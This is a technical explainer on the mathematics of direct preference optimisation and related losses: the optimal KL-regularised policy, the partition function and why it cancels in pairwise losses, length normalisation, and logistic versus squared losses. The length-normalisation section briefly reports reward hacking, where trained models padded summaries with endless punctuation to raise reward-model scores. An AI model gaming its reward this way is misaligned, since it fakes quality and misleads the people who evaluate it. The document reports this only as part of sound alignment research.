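# Pairwise Losses, Squared-Loss Regression and the Normalising Constant in Direct Preference Optimisation

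## What policy are these losses trying to reach?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the human judgements, then uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to increase the reward of the language model's answers. DPO replaces both steps with one loss function and an ordinary supervised training loop. Related methods followed within two years, including IPO, REBEL, SPPO, DRO and QRPO. All six methods are based on the same kind of equation for the best possible policy, although their formulas look quite different. That equation contains one number per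 prompt that nobody can compute by direct summation, and the methods differ largely in how they handle it.

### The objective

A prompt x is the text the model receives, and a response y is a complete answer to it. A policy π is the language model viewed as a probability distribution, so π(y|x) is the probability of producing the whole string y after x. A reward r(x,y) is a score for the response. It can come from a trained reward model or from a mechanical check, such as the share of unit tests a generated program passes.

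Human feedback often comes as preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. DPO relates these pairs to rewards by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. This probability is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal and 73 per cent when y₁'s reward is higher by 1.

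Chasing reward alone would be a mistake. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and a policy free to go anywhere tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues therefore keep the penalty that earlier RLHF work used. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses from π. The reference policy π_ref is the model that training starts from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, again over responses from π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). That difference is the log-ratio of a response: the change in its log-probability, in units called nats, so that a doubled probability is a log-ratio of about 0.69. The number β sets how much a unit of divergence costs.

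### The optimal policy

The maximum has an exact formula. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it by rewriting the objective as a KL divergence, and the argument is short. Define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

and

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the normalising constant or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Now take logarithms in the second line, solve for r, and put the result back into the objective. The reference policy drops out, which leaves

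β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is π*, and its objective value is β log Z(x).

Rearranged, the formula for π* gives every response its own target:

log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

We call the right-hand side the ideal log-ratio target. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, and at the optimum it equals r(x,y) − β log Z(x). Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change this difference, because β log Z(x) also rises by ten.

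The equation holds for every response, whatever its source, which is a large part of its appeal. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) contrasts "policy fitting" methods, which train a model to satisfy the equation, with "policy improvement" methods such as PPO, which need fresh samples from the current model before each gradient step. A policy-fitting method can train on-policy, on responses from the current model, or off-policy, on responses from any other distribution, including a file of old answers.

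### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and β = 0.5.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref · exp(r/β) | π* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, so log Z = 1.027. Dividing each entry by Z gives π*.

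B's probability falls from 0.300 to 0.292, even though its reward of 0.5 is above the average reward under the reference policy, 0.35. To gain probability, B would need a reward above β log Z, which is 0.514 here. By Jensen's inequality, β log Z is at least as high as the average reward for any set of rewards. A heavier penalty lowers it towards the average. At β = 1 it is 0.431, and B's probability would rise to 0.322. A lighter penalty raises it towards the highest reward available.

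In the example, always answering A is not optimal. That policy has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.805, for a total of 0.195, which is less than the 0.35 from leaving the reference policy unchanged. The optimal policy has a reward of 0.675 and a penalty of 0.161, for a total of 0.514, which is again β log Z.

### Why the constant is hard to get

With three responses, Z is easy to compute by hand. A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible strings of length 100, which is far too many to sum over.

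Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so one could estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging the values of exp(r/β). Matrenok and colleagues group responses by reward, which shows that Z(x) depends only on the distribution of rewards that the reference policy produces. It is the moment generating function of that distribution, evaluated at 1/β.

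The exponential makes Z hard to estimate from samples. With β = 0.1, a common setting in practice, response A in the three-response example supplies 99 per cent of Z, although the reference policy produces it only one time in five. An estimate from a sample without A would be too low by a factor of about 80. With a real model, the best responses may appear once in a million draws, or far less often, and still account for most of Z.

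Matrenok and colleagues estimate how many samples per prompt are needed to estimate log Z when rewards are normally distributed. With n samples and a reward spread of σ, the standard error is roughly √((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n), an approximation that holds only when n is much larger than exp(σ²/β²). At σ = 1 and β = 0.1 that threshold is e^100, which they give as about 10^40 samples per prompt, though the exact value is nearer 2.7 × 10^43. The threshold is this large because weighting a standard normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its centre to 1/β, ten standard deviations above the original mean, and nearly all of Z comes from rewards around that point. Only about one draw in 10^23 lands that high, so any sample of practical size misses the region and the estimate comes out much too small.

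If rewards are normally distributed, β log Z is exactly the mean reward plus σ²/(2β). At the same settings, that is five standard deviations above the mean. The optimal policy therefore raises the probability of roughly one reference response in 3.5 million and lowers the probability of all the others. A response with average reward has a target log-ratio of −50 nats, which is the same effect as in B's case but much larger.

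The 10^40 figure assumes a particular reward distribution and depends heavily on the ratio σ/β. Matrenok and colleagues argue that any reward distribution with a right tail causes the same problem. That seems right for unbounded tails, but the problem is less severe when rewards have an upper limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the largest weight is at most e^10, or about 22,000, times the smallest, and the worst case requires thousands of draws per prompt. That takes a lot of computation but is not unreasonable. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, a hundred draws would estimate log Z to within about 0.09 nats. The constant is hard to estimate when β is small compared with the spread of rewards and excellent responses are rare, as is often the case in alignment training.

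### Two choices in every loss

A loss function turns the target equation into a quantity that a computer can minimise. Designing one involves two choices, which discussions of DPO and related methods often conflate. The first is the shape of the loss, which can be logistic, as in classification, or squared, as in regression. The second is what the loss applies to. A pairwise loss uses only the difference between the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt, so log Z, which is the same for both, cancels. A pointwise regression fits the log-ratio of each response to its own target, so log Z does not cancel.

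In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) write the main pairwise methods as a single formula, f(β · d), where d is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Setting f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) gives DPO. Setting f(z) = (z − 1)² gives IPO, identity preference optimisation, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. A hinge, max(0, 1 − z), gives an older method called SLiC. Each of these losses depends only on d, so the normalising constant Z is absent whatever the shape of f.

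*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a squared pairwise loss, but with actual reward values. It starts from the squared error on a single response, which contains Z, and then uses the difference between two responses to eliminate Z.

Three methods use single responses. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which replaces log Z with a fixed number. Direct reward optimisation (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues, trains a second function V(x) to represent β log Z. QRPO, from Matrenok and colleagues, transforms the reward so that Z has an exact formula.

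In the table, d is the difference between two log-ratios, ℓ is the log-ratio of one response, P is a response's probability of winning a comparison, and q is QRPO's transformed reward.

| | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference between two responses** | DPO: −log σ(β·d) | IPO: (d − 1/β)²; REBEL: (β·d − difference in rewards)² |
| **Single response** | none of the six | SPPO: (ℓ − (P − ½)/β)²; DRO: (r − V − β·ℓ)², V learned; QRPO: (q − β log Z − β·ℓ)², Z computed |

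Some of the squared losses measure error in nats and others in units of reward. Using reward units instead of nats multiplies the loss by β², which affects the step size but not the location of the minimum.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks on single responses, probably comes closest to filling the empty corner. But KTO maximises a model of human utility borrowed from prospect theory. Matrenok and colleagues left it out of their experiments partly because it differs so much from the KL-regularised objective.

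The six methods share the form of π* but not always π* itself, because they don't all use the same reward. In DPO the reward is the hidden score behind the Bradley–Terry model, and in REBEL and DRO it is whatever scores they receive. In IPO and SPPO it is the probability that a response beats a rival, which makes sense even when people's preferences are cyclic and no single score could describe them. If Bradley–Terry holds in the three-response example and the rivals come from the reference policy, the win probabilities of A, B and C are 0.652, 0.537 and 0.417, a much narrower range than that of the rewards. At the same β of 0.5, the optimal policy becomes (0.267, 0.317, 0.416), which is much closer to the reference policy, and B gains probability instead of losing it. A β that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to choosing β for another.

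### Notation across the papers

The papers also use different letters for the same quantities. Here β always stands for the strength of the KL penalty, except for IPO's factor of two.

| Method | β in the original notation | Reference policy | The constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | the initial model | Z(x), cancelled |
| IPO | 2τ, if the target gap is 1/β | the initial model | cancelled |
| REBEL | 1/η | the previous round's model | Z(x), cancelled |
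| SPPO | 1/η | the previous round's model | log Z, replaced by η/2 |
| DRO | τ | the initial model | V*(x) = β log Z(x), learned |
| QRPO | β | the initial model | Z, computed |

Mistakes are most likely with IPO, because papers write its parameter differently. In IPO's own objective, τ is the weight on the KL term, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains, and the loss pulls the difference between log-ratios towards 1/(2τ). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the loss in that form. A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), renames τ as β_reg and multiplies both the difference and its target by it, so the target becomes ½. In the version from Richemond and colleagues, the target difference is 1/β. All three agree when τ = β/2. Someone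 who uses β = 0.1 from the Richemond version as τ will train towards a difference of 5 nats instead of the intended 10.

The reference policies also differ in a way that the reference-policy column does not make clear. REBEL and SPPO run in rounds, and each round penalises departure from the model that the previous round produced. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. With fixed rewards and exact optimisation, two rounds at β = 0.5 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.25, which is (0.801, 0.163, 0.037) in the three-response example.

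## Why does the normalising constant cancel when two responses are compared?

The ideal log-ratio target for a response is r(x,y)/β − log Z(x), and only its first term depends on the response. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of y, and take two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the equation for y₂ from the equation for y₁ gives

ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂) = (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β,

and log Z(x) is gone. In the three-response example, A has a reward of 1, B has 0.5 and β is 0.5, so their log-ratios at the optimum should differ by 1 nat. They do: 0.973 − (−0.027) = 1.

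The subtraction loses nothing the policy needs, as long as the differences cover every response. Suppose we know only that A's log-ratio is 1 above B's and 2 above C's. If a is A's log-ratio, the three probabilities are 0.2·e^a, 0.3·e^(a−1) and 0.5·e^(a−2). They have to add up to one, so a must be 0.973. A's target equation then gives log Z = 2 − 0.973 = 1.027, the same value as direct summation. A language model's probabilities add up to one by construction, so training on differences never requires calculating Z.

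The reference policy's probability π_ref(y|x) varies from one response to the next, so it does not cancel and the loss still depends on it. When a dataset's responses come from a model that is no longer available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses and using that as the reference.

### DPO

DPO combines the subtraction with the Bradley–Terry model. Solving the target equation for the reward gives

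r(x,y) = β·ℓ(y) + β log Z(x),

where ℓ(y) is the log-ratio under the optimal policy. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), once for each response, and β log Z(x) appears with a plus sign and a minus sign:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β·ℓ(y₁) + β log Z(x) − β·ℓ(y₂) − β log Z(x)) = σ(β·(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂))).

So far this describes the optimal policy, which nobody has. To get a training method, Rafailov and colleagues put the log-ratios of the model in training in place of the optimal ones and look for the weights that make the recorded judgements most probable. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the negative log-likelihood is

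−log σ(β·(ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l))),

which is the DPO loss. People would prefer A to B 62.2 per cent of the time in the example. Averaged over many such judgements, the loss for this pair is lowest when σ(β·(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))) equals 0.622, which means a difference of 1 nat. The optimal policy meets the corresponding condition for all three pairs at once.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be converted to β times a log-ratio without changing the Bradley–Terry probabilities or the optimal policy. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward leaves exactly β times the log-ratio of that policy. In the example, the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 become 0.486, −0.014 and −0.514.

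The normalising constant cancels whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. Azar and colleagues show that even when no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences, DPO has the same best policy as RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same data, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite. A false Bradley–Terry assumption therefore affects both methods in the same way.

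### IPO

IPO starts from an objective with no hidden score in it. Let μ be the sampling distribution, the one from which the training responses come, and let w(y) be the probability that people prefer y to a random rival from μ. Azar and colleagues maximise

E[w(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses from π. This is the same objective as before, with the win rate in place of the reward and τ in place of β. Its solution therefore has the same form, and the same subtraction gives

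ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ.

This step does not require the Bradley–Terry assumption, but under that assumption a similar objective gives the same optimal policy as DPO. Suppose the objective averages log(p/(1 − p)) over rivals instead of p itself, where p is the probability of beating a given rival. If Bradley–Terry holds, the average for each response is its reward minus the average reward of the rivals. The rivals' average reward is the same for every response to the prompt, so it also cancels, leaving DPO's optimal policy.

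Azar and colleagues then turn the equation into a regression. Over pairs of independent draws from μ, they minimise the average of

(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/τ)².

The optimal policy makes all of these squares zero. It is the only policy that does so if μ, π_ref and every policy considered give positive probability to the same responses.

Unfortunately nobody has the win rates. A preference dataset usually records one judgement per pair, so Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with a label I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if y′ won:

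(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − I/τ)².

The label can replace the difference in win rates as the target once we average over all pairs, because ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) splits into a part for y and a part for y′. The replacement doesn't work for individual pairs. For two equally good responses, the difference in win rates is 0, while the label averages ½.

When both squares are expanded, the squared log-ratio differences are identical. Terms that do not contain the policy do not affect where the minimum is, so only the products of log-ratios and targets could differ. Apart from a common factor, a response y in first position contributes ℓ(y)·w(y) on average, because its label is 1 with probability w(y). In second position, its log-ratio has a minus sign and the label is 1 only if y loses, so it contributes −ℓ(y)·(1 − w(y)). These add up to ℓ(y)·(2w(y) − 1). The regression on win rates gives the same total, because responses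 from μ win half of their comparisons with other responses from μ.

The proof assumes that y and y′ are drawn independently from the same distribution. A dataset that pairs the best of several answers with the worst violates this assumption, so IPO's regression may not produce the policy that maximises IPO's objective.

The last step concerns how to use each record. A judgement that y_w beat y_l can enter the loss twice, as (y_w, y_l) with label 1 and as (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Azar and colleagues use both copies because this lowers the variance of the loss. With d = ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l), the average of the two copies is

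½·(d − 1/τ)² + ½·d² = (d − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The loss for one copy is smallest at d = 1/τ and the loss for the other at d = 0, so their average is smallest halfway between, at d = 1/(2τ). The remaining term, 1/(4τ²), does not depend on the policy. Setting τ = β/2 makes the target 1/β, as in the other common version.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, y₁ always beats y₂, and μ picks each half the time. Against a random answer from μ, each answer is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a 50% chance of winning. The win rates are therefore ¾ for y₁ and ¼ for y₂. Their difference divided by τ is 1/(2τ), which matches the target for the single recorded pair. At τ = 0.5, the optimal policy with a uniform reference policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.73, whereas DPO has no finite optimum on such data.

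The judgements in the three-response example are noisy. Let μ be the reference policy and τ = 0.5, so the target is +1 when the first response of a pair wins and −1 when it loses. These targets average 0.245 for A against B, 0.245 for B against C, and 0.462 for A against C. No policy can match all three averages, because the differences for A–B and B–C must add up to the difference for A–C. The least-squares fit, weighting each pair by how often μ produces it, is 0.231, 0.239 and 0.470. These equal the differences in win rates divided by τ.

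### REBEL

REBEL uses no model of human choice, because it works with rewards that a scoring function returns for each response. Gao and colleagues begin with a squared error for one response,

(r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β·ℓ(y))²,

in which ℓ(y) is measured against the previous round's model. The constant makes this loss unusable as it stands. With two scored responses to the same prompt, they fit the difference instead:

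(β·(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)) − (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)))².

For A and C in the example, the reward difference is 1, so the loss reaches zero at a log-ratio difference of 2. REBEL's target depends on the size of the reward difference, whereas IPO's target is the same whether the preferred response is slightly better or much better. In each round, y comes from the current model, and y′ can come from either the current model or a fixed dataset.

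Gao and colleagues also show that if the fit is exact, meaning the loss is zero for every possible pair, then β·ℓ(y) − r(x,y) is the same number, c(x), for every response to the prompt. Taking exponentials shows that the new policy is proportional to the old one times exp(r(x,y)/β). Because the probabilities add up to one, c(x) must be −β log Z(x), which is −0.514 in the example. This update is a classical optimisation method called mirror descent, whose shortfall in reward shrinks at a rate of 1/T over T rounds. Gao and colleagues call the exact fit a strong assumption, and it is for a language model, since training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

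### The general rule

The three methods use different rewards and two different loss shapes, but neither affects the cancellation. Adding the same number to the log-ratio of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between those log-ratios unchanged. So the normalising constant cancels in any loss that depends on the log-ratios only through these differences.

*Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) derives the general pairwise formula f(β·d) by taking a loss for training a reward model and replacing each reward in it with β·ℓ(y) + β log Z(x).

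Nor does the rule require exactly two responses. It covers a loss that subtracts a group's average log-ratio from each member's, and it covers likelihoods for complete rankings. The usual ranking model is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists and which Rafailov and colleagues mention as an alternative basis for DPO. It builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For scores s, the probability of the order A, B, C is

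e^(s_A)/(e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) · e^(s_B)/(e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)).

Adding a constant c to all three scores multiplies every exponential by e^c. This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of each fraction, so the probability does not change. For example, the probability of this order is 0.315 whether the scores are the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 or the implicit rewards 0.486, −0.014 and −0.514, which are each 0.514 lower.

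Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use this property for programs that have to pass several tests. Their method, POLPO, ranks one program above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Suppose three programs have the results (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), where 1 is a pass. Program 1 then beats program 3, and program 2 is comparable with neither. POLPO uses β times the log-ratio as the Plackett–Luce score and adds up the probabilities of all complete rankings in which program 1 comes before program 3. There are three of them, and their total is

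e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₃)) = σ(s₁ − s₃),

which is the DPO formula for one comparison. With several comparisons, the likelihood generally differs from a sum of DPO losses over pairs, but a constant that depends only on the prompt still cancels, as Yamashita and colleagues point out.

On a small program-writing task with 60 tests and three target programs, POLPO reached a 90 per cent chance of producing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples or slightly fewer, in all five runs for each target. A variant with the same likelihood, which only ranked fully correct programs above the rest, never reached that level within 512,000 samples. POLPO's advantage over that variant therefore came from the extra comparisons. Because the normalising constant Z cancels, those comparisons can enter a single likelihood without an estimate of Z.

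### Where the constant remains

With only one response per prompt, the constant does not cancel because there is no second response to compare, so SPPO, DRO and QRPO each have to supply a value for it. Single-response data are common, since users who click a thumbs-up button have usually seen only one answer.

Pairing up responses from different prompts does not help. For prompts x₁ and x₂, the difference between the ideal log-ratios is

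(r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂))/β − (log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)).

Suppose a second prompt also has three responses, with the same reference probabilities as A, B and C but rewards of 2, 1.5 and 1. Its log Z is 3.027 instead of 1.027. The worst response to this prompt has the same reward as A, but its log-ratio at the optimum is −1.027, compared with 0.973 for A. A loss that pushed responses with equal rewards towards equal log-ratios would therefore pull the model away from the optimal policy on both prompts.

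At least one widely available loss compares responses across prompts. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, lists two versions of a method called AOT. The version for unpaired data sorts the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses into separate lists, then pushes the preferred list above the rejected one at every rank. Two responses at the same rank will often belong to different prompts, so the difference between their constants stays in the loss. The version for paired data removes the constant by subtracting within each prompt before sorting. How much the remaining difference harms the unpaired version presumably depends on how widely log Z varies between prompts and on whether some prompts supply mostly rejected responses.

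### Dividing by length

The least obvious exception is length normalisation. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to have larger log-ratios than short ones. Ordinary supervised training averages its loss over tokens, and it is tempting to do the same in a preference loss by dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens, |y|. But the constant is then divided by two different numbers:

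ℓ(y_w)/|y_w| − ℓ(y_l)/|y_l| = (r(x,y_w)/|y_w| − r(x,y_l)/|y_l|)/β − log Z(x)·(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|).

The last term vanishes only if the lengths are equal or log Z is zero. It can easily outweigh the rewards. For example, if rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 0.1, then log Z is 50. Suppose the preferred response has 50 tokens and a reward of 1, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a reward of 0. At the optimum their log-ratios are −40 and −50, so the preferred response is 10 nats ahead. But their per-token log-ratios are −0.8 and −0.5, which puts the preferred response behind. A loss that pushes the preferred response's per-token log-ratio above the rejected one's would therefore push the model away from the optimal policy on this pair.

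Grinsztajn and colleagues get around the problem by changing the target. They define a length-normalised version of a policy, in which each response's probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled so that the total is one. They then require the length-normalised trained policy to be the optimal policy relative to the length-normalised reference. Three normalising constants appear in this equation, all of them dependent on the prompt alone, and they combine into a single Z′(x):

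ℓ(y)/|y| = r(x,y)/β − log Z′(x).

Subtracting the per-token log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt now cancels log Z′(x). Multiplying by |y| gives the log-ratio of the whole response, |y|·(r(x,y)/β − log Z′(x)). If a 50-token response and a 100-token response have the same reward, the log-probability of the longer one therefore moves twice as far from its reference value, up or down. This target is coherent, but it is not the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty.

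Grinsztajn and colleagues compared DPO and IPO with and without averaging on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With averaging, rewards rose more slowly but went higher before settling at a similar level. The summaries were shorter at first and longer later, and some ended in endless punctuation, a form of reward hacking that was less severe in the unaveraged versions. They excluded the last quarter of training, where this was worst, and found that averaging gave higher rewards at a given length. The experiment covered one task and used the same reward model to rank the training pairs and score the results, so it is only weak evidence that people would prefer the averaged versions.

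The best-performing values of β are more informative. In the appendix, averaging raises the best β from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. The main text describes the increase as tenfold, but these values imply a factor of 30. The models' summaries were roughly 35 to 70 tokens long, so dividing each log-ratio by the summary's length should raise the best β by a factor of about that size.

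This change of scale caused confusion about IPO. Azar and colleagues ran only small experiments with three or four possible actions, where length has no meaning, and their derivation uses the probability of the whole response. TRL's implementation nevertheless averaged over tokens, as Grinsztajn and colleagues noted, and an older version of Hugging Face's documentation attributed the averaging to the IPO paper. According to TRL's release notes (*DPO important fixes*), a correction to the IPO loss led to consistent results. The numbering of the code changes suggests that averaging was that correction or part of it.

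With τ = 0.1, the original loss has a target gap of 5 nats between two whole responses. The averaged loss has a target gap of 5 nats per token, or 250 nats for two responses of 50 tokens each. People who compared "IPO" across codebases may therefore have got conflicting results. The newer documentation no longer mentions averaging in its entry for IPO, and it lists a length-normalised DPO loss, attributed to SimPO, as a separate option.

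SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is not derived from the KL-regularised target. According to PyTorch's documentation, it uses a response's average log-probability as the implicit reward and adds a target margin between the preferred and rejected responses. It has no reference policy, so there is no Z(x) to cancel. The averaged version of DPO gives the same formula, apart from the margin, if the reference model picks every token uniformly at random. Every response then has the same per-token log-probability under the reference model, so that term drops out of the difference. But nobody would use a penalty to keep a model close to choosing tokens at random, so SimPO's justification has to come from its experimental results rather than this derivation.

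## What changes when the pairwise loss is squared instead of logistic?

The normalising constant cancels in both DPO and IPO, so it cannot explain any difference in how they behave. The difference is that DPO applies a logistic loss to the gap d = ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l), while IPO applies a squared loss.

### The gradient on one pair

Differentiating DPO's loss, −log σ(β·d), with respect to the model's weights gives

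−β·σ(−β·d) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)).

The reference policy does not appear in the last bracket because its weights are fixed. IPO's loss, (d − 1/(2τ))², gives

2·(d − 1/(2τ)) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)).

On a single pair, the gradients of the logistic and squared losses are both multiples of the same vector, which is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response's. Both losses therefore move the weights along the same line, and only the scalar multiplying the vector differs.

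The derivative of DPO's loss with respect to the gap d is always negative, so every gradient descent step pushes the gap wider. The derivative's magnitude lies between 0 and β. At β = 0.1, it is 0.05 when training starts and d is 0. It approaches 0.1 on pairs that the model has badly wrong, and falls to 0.027 at a gap of 10 nats and 0.0007 at 50 nats.

The gradient of IPO's loss with respect to the gap is proportional to the gap's distance from the target. With τ = 0.05, which corresponds to β = 0.1, the target is 10 nats. The loss pushes a gap of 0 up and a gap of 20 down with equal strength. It pushes a gap of −50 up six times as strongly, which is a drawback if the pair is that far from the target only because someone mislabelled it.

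### The best gap when people disagree

Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and let d now be the log-ratio of y₁ minus that of y₂. Averaged over many judgements, the derivative of DPO's loss with respect to d is −β·(p − σ(β·d)). It is zero when

β·d = log(p/(1 − p)),

the log-odds of the preference. IPO's average loss is p·(d − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)·(d + 1/(2τ))², which is smallest at

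d = (2p − 1)/(2τ).

| p | DPO: β·d | DPO: d in nats, β = 0.1 | IPO: d in nats, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 69.1 | 9.98 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 10.0 |

Under DPO, moving p from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the best β·d by 0.70, about as much as moving it from 0.50 to 0.67. Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable because it gives small differences between near-certain preferences as much weight as large differences between uncertain ones.

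### Why the KL penalty stops working

In DPO, β only divides the log-odds, so for any p below 1, a tenfold increase in β makes the best gap ten times smaller. At p = 1 the log-odds are infinite and dividing by β changes nothing, so the best policy gives the losing response zero probability however heavy the KL penalty is. Azar and colleagues therefore argue that DPO ignores the KL penalty on deterministic preferences.

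Small samples of judgements are often unanimous even though real preferences seldom are. If people prefer y₁ 80 per cent of the time, three judgements will all favour it about half the time. With the usual single judgement per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since the best Bradley–Terry reward difference for such a pair is also infinite. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids it in practice because the reward model underfits. Regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so a KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

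The argument is strongest for a model that can fit each pair separately. A language model uses the same weights for every pair, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly average out, and the effective p is below 1. This averaging presumably weakens with more passes over the data, as the model memorises individual labels.

### The bandit experiments

To test the argument, Azar and colleagues trained policies that choose among three actions with no prompt. They trained each policy, a softmax over three numbers, for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and ran every setting with ten random seeds.

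One dataset had three judgements: y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c, and y_a beat y_c. DPO's policy converged to always choosing y_a at every τ (here the KL weight for both methods), while IPO's stayed close to the uniform reference when τ was large. Solving IPO's least-squares problem by hand gives y_a a probability of 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.96 at τ = 0.1.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" reports that DPO drives the probability of an action that never wins to zero, while τ limits how far IPO lowers it. The DPO result follows from its loss if the action has lost at least once. But the printed dataset for this experiment contains only y_a beating y_b and y_b beating y_a. The action that never wins, y_c, is not in it, so neither loss would change the score of y_c. The printed dataset is therefore probably a misprint.

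In the last experiment, which had four actions, y₄ beats each rival 75 per cent of the time, and y₁ beats y₂ 99 per cent of the time. y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle, so no Bradley–Terry scores fit these preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a single best policy in its setting, where every action has some chance of being sampled. Unlike IPO's best policy, DPO's generally has no explicit formula.

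At τ = 0.1, Azar and colleagues found that IPO favoured y₄ and DPO favoured y₁, which they attribute to y₁'s 99 per cent win rate against y₂. This explanation does not follow from DPO's loss if all pairs are equally common. With a uniform reference, the win probabilities that DPO's best policy implies for each action must then add up to the action's actual total. Over three opponents, that total is 1.49 for y₁ and 2.25 for y₄, so DPO should also favour y₄. Sampling y₁ against y₂ much more often than the other pairs could reverse the order.

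### Other ways to keep the gap finite

Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping can limit DPO's overfitting. The fading gradient helps because, under plain gradient descent on one pair, it makes β·d grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Raising β·d by one unit therefore multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7. Adam undoes much of this slowing because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. At the learning rate of 0.01 in the bandit experiments, 18,000 steps can move a score by as much as 180. Those runs therefore come close to DPO's limiting behaviour, which a short fine-tuning run may not reach.

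Label smoothing is a more direct remedy. It treats every recorded judgement as having a probability ε of being wrong, so the loss becomes

−(1 − ε)·log σ(β·d) − ε·log σ(−β·d).

The minimum is at β·d = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, β·d is 2.2, so the gap d is 22 nats at β = 0.1. The loss therefore has a finite target without being squared. As in IPO, the gradient reverses beyond the target, and a larger β makes the target gap smaller.

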